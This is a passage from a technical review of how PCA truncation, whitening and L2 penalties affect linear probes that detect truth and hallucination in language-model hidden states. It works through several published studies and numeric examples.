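Twelve vectors remain, two for each topic. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the two vectors for a topic are exact opposites, each half as long as that topic's mean shift. Averaging has also removed nearly all of the within-class variation, which can displace truth from the leading components in an ordinary PCA. PCA here measures how closely the six mean shifts align. If the shifts had equal lengths and were all at right angles, the first component would explain one sixth of the variance, or 17%, and if they were parallel it would explain all of it. A figure of 60% is therefore good evidence that different topics share a truth direction, but it doesn't measure how much of the variance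 in the full hidden state is due to truth.

When Bürger and colleagues added negated statements, the same procedure produced two large components that together explained more than 60% of the variance. The first was nearly parallel to a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The second was nearly parallel to a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. In the raw hidden states, these two directions together account for about 10% of the variance, so the general truth direction accounts for less than that on its own. True and false statements still separate along it with an AUROC of 0.98.

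Bürger and colleagues used labels to find both directions, so the 10% does not show that PCA on the raw hidden states would rank them first and second. They also chose layer 12 because true and false statements from several data sets separate most there, measured by the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. That choice depends on labels too, and it tends to increase truth's share of the variance.

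Poulis and colleagues tracked the general and polarity-sensitive directions across the layers of their own, closely related model. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities ranked the negated ones almost perfectly in reverse, with an AUROC near 0. A leading component that separates true from false statements in an early layer may therefore fail on negated statements.

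In another experiment, Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the training data and fitted a new one. Statements about cities were still linearly separable, apparently because hidden states also contain features that correlate with truth only on that topic. But a direction fitted to affirmative and negated statements about cities no longer worked on other topics. This suggests that if truncation removed the general truth direction, a detector tested only on its training topic could still score well, and a researcher might not notice the loss.

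### Reading a two-dimensional plot

Published scatter plots give conflicting impressions of whether the leading components separate true statements from false ones. *HD-NDEs* (2025) plots the final token's last-layer hidden state for two data sets. On Fact\*, a set of scientific statements adapted from the True-False collection, true and false statements overlap heavily. On TruthfulQA, correct and incorrect answers are much more distinct.

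For Fact\*, the researchers had GPT-4o write an opposite for each statement while changing as few words as possible. For each TruthfulQA question, they chose the correct and incorrect answers whose text differed most, so the separation on TruthfulQA may reflect wording as much as truth.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* uses a milder selection, pairing each correct answer in TruthfulQA with a randomly chosen incorrect one, and still reports clear separation in PCA plots. The plots come from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and the later layers of Qwen2.5-7B, where linear probes reach an AUROC of about 0.91. Correct and incorrect answers can therefore separate without extreme differences in text, though they could still differ in style.

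In *HD-NDEs*, true and false statements from Fact\* overlap in a plot, and detection on that dataset is also weak. SAPLMA, an established detector that uses a small neural network to read the final token's hidden state, had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.66 on Fact\* across six models, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on TruthfulQA. The paper attributes the weak scores to the poor separation in the plot, but that doesn't follow, because SAPLMA reads thousands of dimensions and the plot shows only two.

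A two-dimensional plot can hide a large difference between true and false statements. Suppose that the mean shift is spread evenly over the first 100 components, with a gap of 0.3 within-class standard deviations along each and no correlation between them within a class. The first two components together allow an AUROC of only 0.62, and a plot of them would look like a single cloud. All 100 together put the classes three standard deviations apart and allow an AUROC of 0.98. The first two components are as informative as any other two, but two are too few to separate the classes well. In the earlier example, the plot is equally uninformative because the whole shift lies along one low-variance axis, which the first two components leave out.

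True and false statements can look mixed together even in a plot that includes the direction separating them. Poulis and colleagues used the probe's own direction as one axis of their plots and still describe true and false statements on F4 as almost indistinguishable, although the probe's AUROC there is 0.82. Two Gaussian classes 1.3 standard deviations apart overlap so much that they look like one group, but a detector with that separation ranks four out of five true-false pairs correctly.

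*HD-NDEs* reduces the hidden states further, to a single component. One of its figures follows a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, token by token, along the first component. The values for the last tokens nearly coincide, and the paper concludes that a detector should use the whole sequence of tokens. That may well be right, but the weak scores of detectors that read only the last token are better evidence for it, because two hidden states can coincide along the first component and differ along any of the others. The detector proposed in *HD-NDEs* uses 1,024 components per token, which gave the best results on both data sets among the sizes the researchers tried. One of these data sets is TruthfulQA, where two components already show a visible separation.

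Separation in a plot is more informative than overlap. If a straight line divides the classes in the plot, a linear probe on the full hidden states can divide the same examples at least as well, because every line in the plot corresponds to a set of probe weights. However, the plot cannot show whether the line tracks truth or another difference between the two groups of text, such as answer length or polarity.

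### When one direction is not enough

If truth is spread over several directions, keeping only the largest may not be enough. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) compared a single axis with a full linear probe. He used pairs of statements that differ in one word or phrase, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracted one hidden state from the other in each pair. The axis is the leading singular vector of these differences, the direction along which they are largest overall. This axis differs from a principal component of the hidden states themselves because the subtraction removes most of what the two statements share.

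For Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 16, the held-out AUROCs were:

- 0.938 for the axis and 0.989 for the full probe on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could reproduce;
- 0.792 and 0.854 on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection of more obscure facts, of which the model could complete about a third correctly;
- 0.638 and 0.841 on 250 pairs that mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA.

One of two conclusions Vicidomini draws from these gaps is that truth is more concentrated on a single direction when the model knows the facts, because the gap is 0.051 on common facts and 0.062 on CounterFact. This evidence is weak because the common-facts set has only 45 pairs, which puts a difference of 0.011 well within sampling error. AUROC also compresses differences near 1, so the same gap can reflect different losses of separation. Converting the scores to Mahalanobis distances with the Gaussian formula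 reverses the order, with the axis keeping about 45% of the probe's squared distance on common facts and about 60% on CounterFact.

Vicidomini repeated the CounterFact comparison on 14 models. Of the two Llama models, the one that knew more of the facts had the smaller gap, but for both Gemma and Granite the model that knew more had the larger gap. This contradicts his claim that, within each family, the gap shrinks as the model knows more. The difference is large for Gemma, with a gap of 0.098 for the base model and 0.007 for the instruction-tuned version, which reproduced slightly fewer of the facts.

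His other conclusion, that a single axis is not enough for varied material, has better support. On the mixed set the gap is 0.203, and the axis keeps only about an eighth of the probe's squared distance. The axis has to use one direction for every kind of statement, while the full probe can combine several directions. The comparison lacks a full-probe score for TruthfulQA alone, so some of the gap may come from that data set rather than the mixing. But the result agrees with what Bürger and colleagues found for negation. Vicidomini's own negation test gave a starker result, in which an axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones.

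The size of the gap also depends on where the researcher reads the hidden state. Vicidomini ended every statement with a full stop and read the state there. When he left out the full stop, the last token was the answer word, and the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. The axis also began to separate true from false slightly better than chance at the embedding layer, before the model had processed the sentence. He concludes that the axis was then partly picking up the identity of the answer word. A truth signal that seems to fit on one direction may therefore partly reflect vocabulary, and testing truncation on such data would make truth look easier to preserve than it is.

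## Hallucination benchmarks with matched projections

PCA works well on short statements built from one template, because little besides truth varies between them. Hallucination benchmarks contain questions and conversations on many subjects, so there is more variation within each class, which can outweigh the difference between true and false. Lee and colleagues provide an unusually direct test of what truncation loses on such data, because they evaluated several projections of the same hidden states in the same way.

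### The data

The main experiments use three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets, for a total of nine conditions. Each factual example has a hallucinated counterpart for the same question or conversation. A linear probe with an L2 penalty scores the examples under five-fold cross-validation. Unless stated otherwise, results are from the best-scoring layer in each condition, which was always between layers 12 and 18. Choosing the layer by its score inflates the results slightly, but a stricter procedure changed them by at most 0.010.

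The pairs come from three different processes:

- *TruthfulQA* (2021) contains 817 questions, each with sets of true and false reference answers.
- The dialogue part of HaluEval pairs true responses with hallucinated ones from ChatGPT, as *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) describes. The instructions in *HaluEval* (2023) supply the true response and ask for one that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect".
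- FaithDial works the other way round. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, describe how they edited hallucinated responses from an existing set of conversations into faithful ones.

The rewritten response is the false one in HaluEval and the true one in FaithDial. In both, the label coincides with who wrote the response, so a probe could partly be detecting authorship. This matters for truncation because a difference in style might account for more or less of the variance than a difference in truth.

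Lee and colleagues rule out response length as the explanation. Length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.610, and regressing it out of the data changed the probe's AUROC by no more than 0.003. Two of their other arguments are weaker. The result replicates across the three models, but a stylistic difference would too, because all three process the same text. Random labels reduce the probe to chance, but they would also do so if the probe were detecting style.

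Their best evidence is an intervention on Qwen2.5-7B. Adding multiples of the mean shift δ to the hidden state at layer 18 changed the model's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA by 0.058 between the lowest and highest multiples, while ten random directions had no systematic effect. This suggests that δ is related to which answers the model prefers, but the experiment was a pilot on one model and one dataset.

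### How much variance the mean shift has

The variance along δ is less than 3% of the total, and some of it is scatter within the classes. If two equally common classes have averages D within-class standard deviations apart, the difference between the averages accounts for D²/(4 + D²) of the variance along δ. D ranges from 1.16 to 1.69 over the nine conditions. At the average of 1.52, the share is 37%, so the difference between factual and hallucinated examples makes up at most about 1.1% of the total variance.

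A rule that keeps 95% of the variance could therefore discard all of the signal that separates true from false outputs. Comparing the projections gives some evidence on whether it would.

### Five dimensions chosen in three ways

The variance-based projection in the study uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives the same directions as PCA when the data are centred. PLS-DA, the classification form of partial least squares, chooses directions that have high covariance with the label. After either projection, a linear probe is trained on the remaining coordinates. Each score in the table is an average over the three models, and the last column also averages over the three datasets.

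| Input to the probe | Dimensions | AUROC on TruthfulQA | AUROC on all three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive PCA | 5 | 0.699 | – |
| SVD | 5 | 0.795 | – |
| SVD | 100 | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| PLS-DA | 2 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| PLS-DA | 5 | 0.926 | 0.941 |
| Full hidden state | 3,584–4,096 | 0.940 | 0.952 |

With five dimensions, PLS-DA scores 0.131 higher than SVD. SVD needs 100 components to match five-component PLS-DA on TruthfulQA, and even with 100 it falls short over all three datasets. A researcher who keeps only a few principal components, as for a plot, discards most of the information a detector could use.

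The 0.795 is still far above chance. Under the Gaussian formula, five principal components keep about 28% of the full probe's squared Mahalanobis distance, although they are only about 0.1% of the directions. So the leading components are individually much more informative than the average one. PCA therefore does better here than it would if δ had no preferred direction, in which case the leading components should be the least informative. However, the full probe was trained on a limited number of examples, so low-variance components might hold further information that it also failed to use.

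Contrastive PCA did worst, even though it can use the labels by comparing two datasets. *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis* (Abid, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to find directions along which one dataset varies much more than another. It subtracts a multiple of the second dataset's covariance matrix from the first's and takes the leading directions. Each covariance matrix describes scatter around its own dataset's average, so if the two datasets are the factual and hallucinated examples, the calculation does not include the difference between their averages.

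Abid and colleagues state that the method does not seek to discriminate between the two datasets. The label "gcPCA" in the results suggests a later variant, developed by de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, but that variant also looks for differences in patterns of variation. A projection can therefore use labels and still miss the mean shift if it uses them to compare variation rather than means.

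### Scores that disagree

The paper's tables give different AUROCs for the mean-difference direction, δ, on TruthfulQA. The table comparing five-dimensional projections gives 0.893 and marks δ as a method that does not capture several dimensions. The detailed results for each condition give 0.815 to 0.823 for δ alone and 0.888 to 0.893 for δ with four more directions, so the 0.893 in the comparison table is probably a five-dimensional score.

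The same comparison gives a TruthfulQA score of 0.834 for Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that uses a single direction. In the detailed results, the method averages 0.818 on TruthfulQA and 0.834 over all nine conditions, so the comparison seems to mix figures from different sets of conditions.

On HaluEval and FaithDial, the Gaussian formula predicts the AUROC of δ alone to within 0.02. But on TruthfulQA, it predicts about 0.87 to 0.88 from the reported distances of 1.57 to 1.69, well above the reported scores. This may be because δ was estimated from relatively few TruthfulQA examples and separates those examples better than new ones.

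The discrepancies don't change the main comparison, because they are smaller than the 0.131 gap between SVD and PLS-DA, and the PLS-DA score of 0.926 also appears in the paper's main results. The five-dimensional SVD score can't be checked this way, so its third decimal place deserves little weight.

### From five components to 100

With 100 components, the average loss from SVD is 0.023, and the loss is between about 0.014 and 0.035 in all nine conditions. Under the Gaussian model, the 100 components keep roughly 78% of the full probe's squared distance on average, and about 86% on TruthfulQA. Most of the signal that the first five components miss therefore lies between the sixth and hundredth components.

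Other choices matter at least as much. Moving a full-dimensional probe from the best layer to the last one costs 0.034, which is more than truncation to 100 components does. The penalty matters too. Without one, a probe on the full hidden state averages 0.928 in the detailed results, about the same as SVD, so a researcher who did not tune the penalty might conclude that truncation was free. (Another of the paper's tables gives the unpenalised probe 0.950, which would leave truncation behind again.)

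Keeping 100 principal components also worked better than keeping 100 entries of the hidden state. Lee and colleagues trained probes on both. Probes on 100 random entries scored 0.840, and probes on 100 entries chosen with the labels scored 0.919. Probes on the 100 leading components scored 0.929, although the labels were used to choose only the layer, not the components. Each component combines all the entries, so it can collect a signal that is spread thinly across them.

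The loss was largest on FaithDial, at 0.033, compared with 0.021 on HaluEval and 0.015 on TruthfulQA. FaithDial also has the smallest average separation along δ. The separation may be small because an edited response keeps much of the original, so the edit changes the hidden state less than the conversation does, but the study does not test this explanation.

Experiments with small neural networks show the same pattern. On the instruction-tuned versions of the models, Lee and colleagues trained a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, with and without PCA to 64 dimensions:

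| Layer | Dataset | MLP with PCA | MLP without PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | TruthfulQA | 0.895 | 0.913 |
| Last | HaluEval | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| Last | FaithDial | 0.843 | 0.889 |
| Last | Average | 0.883 | 0.908 |
| Best | TruthfulQA | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Best | HaluEval | 0.948 | 0.956 |
| Best | FaithDial | 0.926 | 0.947 |
| Best | Average | 0.938 | 0.950 |

PCA lowered the score in all six comparisons, and the drop was again largest on FaithDial. On average, the drop was twice as large at the last layer as at the best one. A pipeline that uses the last layer by default and then truncates therefore lowers its score at both steps, and truncation lowers it more than it would at the best layer.

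These losses are smaller than the effect of the L2 penalty. Strengthening the penalty raised the AUROC of a linear probe on the best layer of the same models from 0.935 to 0.957, without any projection. That gain of 0.022 is nearly twice what the MLP lost to PCA. The linear probe with the stronger penalty also beat the MLP trained without PCA, so there is little reason to use the more complicated classifier on these data.

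Lee and colleagues claim more broadly that low-dimensional projections and methods that discard the raw hidden states should all do worse than a well-penalised linear probe. They compare the probe with 12 other detectors, and every one with a score on its own training dataset did worse. But few of these detectors truncate by variance. For instance, one reduces the whole stack of layers to 12 numbers that describe how the length of the hidden state changes, so its score of 0.773 is weak evidence about PCA.

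The paper's scores don't support its additional claim that the alternatives rank strictly by how explicitly they preserve the mean shift. A detector that finds the discriminant direction at each of 15 layers scored 0.862, while one that projects hidden states onto 256 vocabulary dimensions without targeting the mean shift scored 0.885.

### Why whitening made detection worse

When Lee and colleagues whitened the hidden states before training a probe, the AUROC was only 0.790. The ordinary probe scored between 0.937 and 0.963 in all nine conditions, and SVD with 100 components never fell below 0.917. Whitening divides the coordinate along each principal component by its standard deviation, which gives every direction the same variance. It performed poorly even though it removes PCA's preference for directions with large variance and discards no direction in which the training data vary.

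Whitening does harm because the probe is trained on a limited sample. With the exact covariance matrix and unlimited data, the probe could reverse whitening by adjusting its weights. Suppose one direction has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 0.01. To have the same influence on the score, the second needs a weight 100 times as large, so its L2 penalty is 10,000 times as large. An ordinary probe therefore relies on a low-variance direction only when doing so fits the labels much better. After whitening, the penalty is the same for both directions, so it no longer discourages the probe from using thousands of low-variance directions whose apparent shifts are mostly noise.

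A rough calculation shows that sampling error alone is enough to lower the AUROC from 0.940 to about 0.79. One pair for each TruthfulQA question gives 1,634 examples, of which about 1,300 are available for training in each fold. In whitened coordinates, sampling error adds about 4/n to the estimated squared distance for every direction, or about 12.6 in total for 4,096 directions. The full probe's AUROC of 0.940 corresponds to a real squared distance of only about 4.8. A probe whose weights are the estimated mean difference in those coordinates would then have an AUROC of about 0.79. The close match with the measured 0.790 is partly luck, since the calculation treats the covariance as known and assumes that the true distance equals the trained probe's.

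Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, reached a similar conclusion about training by gradient descent. On unwhitened data, a linear model learns the large principal components before the small ones, so stopping early keeps out much of the noise. Whitening removes that order, so the model has to fit signal and noise at the same time. When there are no more examples than dimensions, whitening also makes all the training examples equally long and mutually perpendicular, so no two are more alike than any other two. Wadia and colleagues expect the harm to be small once the examples far outnumber the dimensions. Their theorems do not directly cover penalised logistic regression, though the paper connects early stopping with penalties on the weights.

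This limits the earlier result that, for a given shift, a low-variance component helps a detector more than a high-variance one. That result holds when the shift is known. When a researcher has to estimate the shift from 1,300 examples, treating all directions equally can do more harm than dropping most of them. Keeping the low-variance directions helps only if the training method also limits their influence on the probe.

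### What deleting the mean shift shows

Lee and colleagues also removed the direction δ from the hidden states and trained a new probe on what remained. Its AUROC averaged 0.499 and stayed between 0.490 and 0.506 in all nine conditions. They take this as evidence that a single mean-shift component dominates the signal, and list the result among their reasons for thinking the signal is genuine.

The result follows from the procedure. Removing δ makes the two class averages equal, and *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can then do better than a constant one under any convex loss, including the logistic loss. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at that class's average score. Because the predictor is linear, the average score is the score of the average hidden state, which is now the same for both classes. Predicting that one score for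 every example therefore does at least as well.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic probe fitted to such data gives every example the same score, so its AUROC on those data is exactly 0.5. On new examples the averages are only approximately equal, so the AUROC can differ slightly from 0.5, as in the nine conditions.

Deleting δ would therefore reduce a linear probe to chance for any label, even one that tracked only style, and however many directions the signal occupied. In the earlier example, with within-class covariance diag(100, 25, 1) and δ = (10, 0, 2), removing δ lowers the best linear probe's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.50, but a probe that uses only the position along δ reaches just 0.77.

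The rest of the signal comes from a direction at right angles to δ, along which the classes have the same average. This direction is useless on its own, but variation along it has a correlation of −0.89 with variation along δ, so a probe that combines the two can cancel much of the noise. Removing δ therefore also removes the benefit of the second direction.

The same pattern appears in the real data. A probe that uses only δ averages 0.834, while the full probe averages 0.952. Under the Gaussian formula, δ alone therefore provides about a third of the full probe's squared distance. The full probe does better because its direction also accounts for how the examples scatter within each class.

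Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis makes this adjustment with a stabilised estimate of the within-class covariance, and it closes about 73% of the gap to reach about 0.92. This is better evidence than the deletion test for the paper's view that the signal is mainly a difference in averages, because the method separates the classes using only that difference. It also means that a truncation could keep most of δ and still lose the directions that help cancel its noise.

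Work on removing attributes such as gender from word representations shows how much the result depends on which direction the researcher deletes. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which removes the direction that a trained classifier uses. The paper reports that one removal is not enough, because new classifiers can often still recover the attribute. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that this method generally needs 10 to 15 rounds, whereas removing the difference between the group averages takes one. A non-linear classifier could still identify gender with 81.6% accuracy afterwards.

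A linear probe that performs at chance after the deletion does not show that the information is gone. Lee and colleagues found that an MLP and a linear probe differed by no more than 0.002 on the full hidden states at the best layer. That supports a linear boundary for ordinary detection, but it does not show what a non-linear probe would find after the deletion.

### The limit to paired examples

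The comparison of projections covers only matched pairs of supplied text, so the two classes are equally common, which favours PCA in one respect. If only 10% of a model's answers were hallucinated and nothing else changed, the difference between the classes would account for at most about 0.4% of the variance, down from at most 1.1%.

Model-generated answers may also differ from supplied ones in more than their proportions. In a pilot on TruthfulQA, the mean-shift direction from the pairs scored 0.477, no better than chance, on answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so Lee and colleagues limit their geometric claims to pairs. The loss from truncation, 0.023 at 100 components, was also measured on pairs, and a detector of generated answers needs its own comparison of projections.

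## Studies in which truncation cost little

Lee and colleagues tested matched pairs of factual and hallucinated text and found that truncation to 100 components lowered the AUROC in every condition, but only by 0.023 on average. Four other studies kept 50 to 512 components and reported effects of that size or smaller.

Two of these studies detect false outputs in the usual sense. Rathmayr and colleagues look for unsupported responses, and Roy and colleagues look for wrong trivia answers. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studies a model's errors on medical exam questions. The main label is "overthinking", meaning a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right in at least six of ten attempts. The probe has to distinguish these errors from other errors. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*,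 separate rhetorical questions from questions that seek information, so their label is unrelated to truth.

| Study | Components kept | Alternative tested | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathmayr and colleagues | 512 | 256 or 1,024 components | AUROC changes by at most 0.007 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | 512 | Full hidden state, tuned penalty | AUROC rises by 0.006 to 0.010 |
| Yao and colleagues | 64 | Full hidden state, difference-of-means probe only | AUROC changes by less than 0.01 |
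| Liu | 50 | 20 or 100 components | Accuracy changes by at most 0.5 percentage points |
| Roy and colleagues | 97 to 184 (95% of variance) | 85%, 90% or 99% of variance | AUROC changes by at most 1–2% |

Only Rathmayr and colleagues report a trained probe on the full hidden state next to a trained probe on the truncated one.

### Trained probes with and without truncation

Rathmayr and colleagues' full-dimensional probes overfitted at the default penalty, and truncating to 512 components raised the AUROC by 0.028 for their smallest observer model and by 0.102 for Llama 3.1 8B. They then tried 11 penalty strengths with and without truncation, chose among them using only the training data, and scored the test data once. With the chosen penalties, the full-dimensional probes reached AUROCs of 0.886 to 0.900, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for the truncated probes. The full-dimensional probe scored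 higher for all four observers, and no confidence interval for the difference included zero.

A tuned penalty therefore does only slightly better than PCA. Under the Gaussian formula, 512 components keep more than 90% of the squared distance that the tuned full-dimensional probe achieves. Rathmayr and colleagues had decided in advance to drop PCA only if doing so gained more than 0.015, so they kept it. When they averaged the probe's score with that of a second detector, as they recommend, the gain from dropping PCA shrank to between 0.001 and 0.004.

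This study is the best evidence that a detector of false outputs can perform almost as well after truncation. It covers four models, a realistic label and more than 15,000 training examples. The study used the test data to choose the width of 512 components, but that hardly matters because 256 and 1,024 components score nearly the same.

The other two studies of model errors are weaker tests because their probes had little signal to lose. Roy and colleagues' best AUROCs range from 0.583 to 0.726 across seven models. For the lowest, a change of 0.015 would be nearly a fifth of the margin over chance. Liu's probe for overthinking is 71.6% accurate, while always guessing the larger class gives 66.7%, so half a percentage point is about a tenth of the gain. Other probes in the same study separate correct answers from particular kinds of error with 76% to 82% accuracy, and stability on those tasks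 would be stronger evidence. Liu does not specify which task was used to compare 20, 50 and 100 components.

Roy and colleagues tested their choice of 95% against other thresholds, and including 99% made the test more useful. In the earlier example with total variances of 100, 25 and 2, the third component holds all of the signal but only 1.6% of the variance. Thresholds of 85%, 90% and 95% drop it, while 99% keeps it and raises the best AUROC from 0.50 to 0.92. Roy and colleagues saw no such jump in their data. However, each probe had only 400 training examples, so noise from the extra components could have cancelled a modest gain in signal.

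The two studies also show that a percentage of variance is a poor guide to the number of components. Fifty components captured more than 95% of the variance at every layer of Liu's data, even though Liu first rescaled each entry, which usually raises the number needed. Roy and colleagues needed two to four times as many and did not mention rescaling. Liu may have needed fewer because the data came from the last token of finished answers, which tend to end in similar ways.

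In all these studies, the researchers may simply have kept enough components to capture most of the signal. The 100-component result of Lee and colleagues fits this explanation, because most of what their first five components missed was in components 6 to 100. But a score that stays level as k changes is evidence only about the components in the range tested. In the earlier example with a mean shift of (10, 0, 2), the best AUROC is 0.76 with either one or two components and 0.94 with all three, so comparing only k = 1 and k = 2 would wrongly suggest that the number of components does not matter.

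### An L2 penalty as soft truncation

PCA and a tuned penalty gave similar results because they act on the same components. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, shows this most clearly. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus α|w|², where α sets the strength of the penalty. The principal components are uncorrelated, so the problem splits into a separate problem for each component. Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, give the solution. In the present notation, ridge multiplies the unpenalised weight on component j by

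nλ_j / (nλ_j + α),

where n is the number of examples and λ_j is the variance of the component. This is the bias against low-variance directions that whitening removes.

With 1,000 examples and components whose variances are 100, 1 and 0.01, ridge multiplies the weights by these factors:

| Penalty α | Variance 100 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
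| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Ridge regression halves the weight of a component whose variance equals α/n. It keeps most of the weight of components with much higher variance and removes nearly all of it from those with much lower variance, so α/n acts as a gradual cut-off. *Double Descent* (2024) notes that ridge approximates regression on the leading components when every eigenvalue is either large or small. Polson and Scott (2010), in *Local Shrinkage Rules, Lévy Processes, and Regularized Regression*, build on earlier work that puts ridge, principal component regression and partial least squares into one framework.

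A rough version of the formula holds for logistic regression, with nλ_j reduced to at most a quarter of its size. This explains why the default penalty did not work for Rathmayr and colleagues. The scikit-learn default corresponds to α = 1, which with 15,090 examples puts the blurred cut-off at a variance of about 0.0003. The average component of their rescaled data has a variance of 1, so the penalty barely shrank most components. A penalty also adds little after truncation. Changing its strength barely affected the probes on 512 components, and in the data of Roy and colleagues the penalty changed the AUROC by at most 0.8%.

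Dhillon and colleagues also prove a result in favour of truncation. If an analyst fits ordinary least squares to the components whose variance is at least α/n and drops the rest, the expected excess error is at most four times that of ridge with penalty α. The proof compares the two methods one component at a time. On a component that the analyst keeps, truncation has the full sampling error, and ridge has at least a quarter of it because it shrinks the least squares coefficient by no more than half. Dropping a component loses its whole signal, and ridge loses at least a quarter as much on the same component.

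Ridge regression can do arbitrarily worse than truncation. Dhillon and colleagues show this with a case in which one high-variance component holds all of the signal and many weaker components hold none. A light ridge penalty lets in noise from the weak components, and a heavy one shrinks the signal. Simulations in *Calibrated Principal Component Regression* (2025) also favor truncation when the signal lies in the leading subspace. Truncation then has low error and ridge has much higher variance, but truncation's error grows rapidly as the signal moves out of that subspace.

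The factor of four applies only to squared error in a regression whose cut-off matches the penalty, so it does not cover the usual rules for choosing k. A rule that keeps 95% of the variance, or always 64 components, does not depend on α/n and can drop components that a sensible penalty would have left almost unchanged.

Because the two methods are similar, comparing them can understate how much signal truncation loses. If the penalty is heavy, the full-dimensional baseline has already discounted many of the directions that truncation removes, so the two probes will agree even if both have missed a large part of the signal.

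A two-dimensional example shows how much of the loss from truncation a heavy ridge penalty can hide. Dropping the uninformative middle axis from the previous example leaves two axes that are uncorrelated within each class, with within-class variances of 100 and 1 and a mean shift of (10, 2) between two equally common classes. The first component holds 98.6% of the total variance, and truncation to it lowers the best AUROC from 0.94 to 0.76. Ridge on both components, with the covariance known exactly, gives an AUROC of 0.93 when α/n is 1, 0.83 when it is 10 and 0.78 when it is 100. A researcher who used the heaviest of these penalties would compare 0.78 with 0.76 and conclude that truncation barely lowers the AUROC.

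With unlimited data, tuning would select a light penalty, which would reveal the signal lost to truncation. With limited data and thousands of noisy components, tuning may select a heavy penalty because the noise would harm the probe more than losing the signal would. The tuned baseline of Rathmayr and colleagues therefore measures what an L2-penalised probe can extract from 15,090 examples. This is the relevant measure for someone building a detector with that much data, and it shows that truncation reduced performance very little. It is less conclusive as evidence about how much signal the low-variance components contain.

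Unlike hard truncation, soft truncation doesn't force any weight to exactly zero. If the mean shift in the example were (0, 2), ridge would put all its weight on the second axis and reach 0.92 at any penalty, while truncation would leave a probe at chance. The full-dimensional comparison therefore rules out the possibility that the discarded components hold nearly all of a strong signal.

### Why a difference-of-means probe is a weak test

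As α grows, the ridge weights become proportional to the mean shift δ. The unpenalised weight on component j is proportional to (v_j·δ)/λ_j, and a very heavy penalty multiplies it by a factor proportional to λ_j, which leaves v_j·δ. In the limit, the probe scores each example by δ·h. This is called a difference-of-means probe, and Yao and colleagues used it to test truncation.

The study used posts from Twitter and Reddit, and its main results come from two large models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. For the difference-of-means probe, the AUROC with 64 components was within one percentage point of the AUROC with the full hidden state across models and layers. Because of this result, the study also used 64 components for two trained probes, one logistic and one with a hinge loss, but it reports no full-dimensional scores for either.

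They also argue that the components after the 64th are unlikely to add a meaningful signal, because the 64th explains well under 1% of the variance and each later one explains less. But the Reddit data have 384 training examples, which vary along at most 383 directions, so up to 319 components could follow the 64th. If the 64th explained 0.2% of the variance, those 319 could together explain up to 64%. Even a tiny total share would not rule out a meaningful signal, as Jolliffe's examples show.

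The following derivation, which is not in their paper, shows why the difference-of-means comparison can't settle it either. Write the score as a sum over components:

δ·h = Σ (v_j·δ)(v_j·h).

The components are uncorrelated, so the variance of the score is also a sum, and component j contributes

(v_j·δ)²λ_j.

The usefulness of principal component v_j to the best linear probe is (v_j·δ)²/λ_j, where δ is the difference between the class means and λ_j is the variance along v_j. A component's influence on the difference-of-means probe instead grows with its variance, so for a given mean shift, that probe gives the least influence to the most useful components.

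A low-variance component contributes little to the variance of the score, even if it separates true from false perfectly. The distance between the class averages accounts for π(1−π)(v_j·δ)² of the variance along component j, so this quantity cannot exceed λ_j. If the classes are equally common, (v_j·δ)² is therefore at most 4λ_j, and the component contributes at most 4λ_j² to the variance of the score.

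In the two-dimensional example, the components compare as follows:

| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 125.2 | 1.8 |
| Mean shift along it | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Share of the variance of the difference-of-means score | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| AUROC on its own | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The second component is the better detector, but it barely affects the difference-of-means score. Dropping it lowers the AUROC of that probe only from 0.769 to 0.762, while the AUROC of the best linear probe falls from 0.943 to 0.762.

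The example shows that we should expect a change of less than one point whether or not the later components matter to a trained probe. Its numbers are invented, so they are not evidence that Yao and colleagues lost anything by truncating. Their result does rule out the possibility that the first 64 components contained none of the mean shift. If that were so, the truncated difference-of-means probe would have been at chance, but it reached about 0.8 in the deeper layers.

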